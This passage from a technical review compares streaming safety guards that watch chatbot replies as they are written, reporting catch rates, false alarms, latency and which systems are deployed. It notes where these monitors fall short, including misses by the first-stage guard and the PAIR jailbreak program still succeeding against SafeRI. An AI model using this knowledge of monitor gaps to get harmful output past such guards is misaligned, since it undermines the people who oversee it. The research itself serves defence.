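PGuard can block fewer ordinary replies by passing the replies it flags to a slower guard that reasons before giving a verdict. On ordinary replies from the Alpaca dataset, PGuard flagged 0.215%, or about one in 465, and the slower guard had to check only those. After this second check, the system blocked 0.056%, or 16 replies.

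The second guard can't catch anything that PGuard misses. In a test with attempts to trick the chatbot, adding the second guard raised the share of flagged replies that were unsafe from 95% to 100%, while the share of unsafe replies caught stayed at 86.4% (19 of 22). The test was too small to estimate either figure precisely.

### SafeRI: a head that switches on an adapter

*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, September 2026) comes closest to Director because it changes the probabilities of upcoming tokens while the model writes. It was built for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. It has a head that detects danger and an adapter that responds to it. The adapter is a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that a program can switch on or off, and it is applied to five of the model's middle layers.

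At each token, the head estimates the probability that the reply is about to become unsafe. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, the adapter switches on for the next eight tokens, and another high estimate restarts the count. The current token is unaffected because the model has already computed its probabilities. When the adapter is off, the model chooses tokens exactly as it would without the adapter.

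SafeRI's head determines only when to intervene, unlike Director's, which determines which tokens become less likely. SafeRI's adapter learned what to write from corrected examples. To make these examples, Ma and colleagues cut unsafe replies just before the first risky token, then added a transition such as "I should stop here" and a safe continuation.

The table shows average scores out of 100 for Qwen3.5-9B on five safety tests and three tests of general ability with images.

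| System | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B alone | 86.56 | 67.85 |
| With SafeRI | 88.88 | 67.64 |
| With the adapter always on | 89.41 | 60.44 |
| Trained with DPO | 88.85 | 44.95 |

Leaving the adapter on all the time made the model slightly safer than SafeRI did but reduced its general ability by more than seven points. It also lowered the score on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, from 90.5 to 81.3. These results support intervening only when necessary.

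The safety gain is small and depends on the settings. On three other models it was between 0.7 and 1.2 points. When Ma and colleagues kept the adapter on for twelve tokens at a time instead of eight, safety on Qwen3.5-9B fell to 86.54, no better than the model alone. They had also tuned the settings on benchmarks from the main evaluation, so the reported gain may be too high. SafeRI hardly helped against PAIR, a program that keeps rewriting a harmful request until the model complies. PAIR succeeded within ten attempts 24.1% of the time with SafeRI and 25.3% without it.

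SafeRI also slows the model down. On 20 harmful requests, replies took 18.7% longer than the unguided model's, even though they were shorter.

### Tokens, sentences or predicted outcomes

Qwen3Guard's boundary labels take a lot of resources to make. Three teams argued in 2026 that guards don't need these labels, but the teams disagree about what to use instead.

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that single tokens carry too little meaning and that a guard should judge whole sentences. Their 4-billion-parameter guard checks each sentence while the chatbot writes the next one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. A check takes 36 milliseconds, usually less than the chatbot needs to write a sentence, so in simulations at ordinary speeds the checks added only 36 milliseconds in total. The user still has to wait for the first complete sentence.

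SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences across five test sets. The table compares it with Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter streaming model on the four sets that other researchers made.

| Test set | Caught within two sentences, SentGuard | Caught within two sentences, Qwen3Guard | False alarms, SentGuard | False alarms, Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
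| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The measure counts sentences from the start of the reply, not from the point where it becomes unsafe. If a reply turns unsafe in its fifth sentence, a guard that correctly waits until then to flag it counts as too slow. This puts Qwen3Guard at a disadvantage, since it learns from its labels to wait.

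Kavumba and colleagues at the Japanese company SB Intuitions think a guard should predict how the reply will end. To train their guard, StreamGuard, four language models each write four continuations of every prefix, and the guard learns to predict the average harmfulness of the 16 completed replies. FUDGE's classifier estimates the same kind of quantity, but learns from one ending per training text.

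Qwen3Guard's labels also start from sampled continuations, but its 85% threshold discards most of the information about how likely harm is. If 12 of 16 continuations are harmful, StreamGuard's target is 0.75, whereas Qwen3Guard labels the prefix safe. StreamGuard can therefore learn to react to "To build a bomb, first you must" before any instructions appear. Its targets are attached to text spans rather than to one model's tokens, so the researchers could reuse them to train guards from other model families.

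On the 813 replies from the Qwen3Guard delay test, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard raised an alarm by the end of the marked sentence for 92.6% and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard raised an alarm by that point for 89.9% and missed 7.9%. False alarm rates on XSTest were almost equal, at 4.5% for StreamGuard and 4.6% for Qwen3Guard. StreamGuard's modest advantage also appeared with smaller models.

StreamGuard's forecast depends on which models write the continuations. When Kavumba and colleagues used only a small Llama model, 93.8% of alarms were on time, compared with 85.9% when they used only a small Qwen model. FUDGE also depends on its training text. A StreamGuard trained on one chatbot's continuations might raise too many alarms for a chatbot that is less likely to produce harmful text.

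Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, go further and use no token-level training at all. They argue that a guard trained on whole replies must already recognise risk as it reads. To find those signals, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an internal state into many separate features, few of them active at once. They rank each feature by how strongly it distinguishes unsafe samples from safe ones:

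score = (mean in unsafe samples − mean in safe samples) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

NExT-Guard typically keeps the 32 best features and adds up their activity at each token, weighted by these scores. In the team's own tests, it averaged an F1 of 84.3 on replies, compared with 77.0 for the best rival streaming guard. But the lead comes entirely from one of the three test sets, Safe-RLHF. On the other two combined, Qwen3Guard's 4- and 8-billion-parameter streaming models both did slightly better.

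Lin and colleagues later measured an average F1 of 63.4 for NExT-Guard on eight test sets. The retest may be unfair, because they had to set the threshold themselves and they list NExT-Guard as running on the ordinary Qwen3-8B rather than on the safety model that Fang and colleagues used. On the three kinds of data that both teams used, the retest scores were only 5 to 9 points lower. The much lower scores came on test sets that were not in the original table, especially XSTest.

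The teams disagree about whether Qwen3Guard flags unsafe text too early or too late. Fang and colleagues had people mark the first explicitly unsafe token in 300 replies and found that Qwen3Guard tended to raise alarms before it, which they attribute to sensitivity to keywords. Yu and colleagues found it too slow. Both findings can be right, because an early alarm counts as a mistake in the first test and a success in the second.

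Exact token labels therefore seem unnecessary, but labels for partial text do help. SentGuard caught 88.7% of unsafe WildGuardTest replies within two sentences. That fell to 61.3% when Yu and colleagues trained it on complete replies alone. PGuard also learns from labelled passages rather than single tokens. Its results suggest that memory can fix much of the instability that Yu and colleagues criticise. With running averages as memory, its risk score stayed high for at least 50 tokens in a row in about 93% of flagged replies, compared with 60% to 69% without memory.

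### False alarms on harmless text

Lin and colleagues ran several guards on harmless replies. In the table, the "suspicious-looking" column averages results on XSTest and OR-Bench, both of which contain harmless text that resembles harmful text. WildChat contains conversations with real users, so some of the replies flagged there may be harmful.

| Guard | Suspicious-looking replies | Alpaca replies | WildChat replies |
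|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, whole reply | 1.63% | 0.46% | 3.94% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, streaming | 0.45% | 0.12% | 1.94% |
| PGuard, recurrent version on Qwen3.5-9B | 4.43% | 0.24% | 4.69% |
| NExT-Guard | 44.13% | 0.43% | 8.10% |

PGuard has a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard's streaming model but raises more false alarms, so its second check matters more. NExT-Guard's 44% false-alarm rate would make it unusable for sensitive subjects, although a different threshold might lower the rate.

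False-alarm rates are comparable only within one study. For Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter streaming model on XSTest replies, Lin and colleagues measured a rate of 0.8%, Yu and colleagues 3.8%, and Kavumba and colleagues 4.6%. A developer choosing a threshold would need to test it on the service's own conversations.

SafeRI's false alarms are less disruptive because they change a few words instead of ending the reply. On two safety tests, 4% to 8% of its first activations occurred in harmless text. These percentages are shares of activations, not of harmless replies, so they can't be compared with the figures in the table.

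### Which systems are in use

The evidence for deployment is mostly second-hand. Lin and colleagues describe two production systems that run classifiers on a chat model's internal state. Anthropic's selects conversations for a larger classifier to check, and Google DeepMind's does the same for Gemini, sending less than 10% of traffic to a check that takes more compute. Both follow the two-tier pattern and use the internal classifiers for detection rather than to guide word choice.

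Anyone can download and use Qwen3Guard, including commercially, but its technical report describes experiments rather than a live service. PGuard is built for SGLang, software that companies use to run large models, and its makers were still planning the full release in November 2026. SafeRI, SentGuard, StreamGuard and NExT-Guard are research systems. Fang and colleagues have published NExT-Guard's code, and Kavumba and colleagues planned to release StreamGuard's materials once their paper was accepted.
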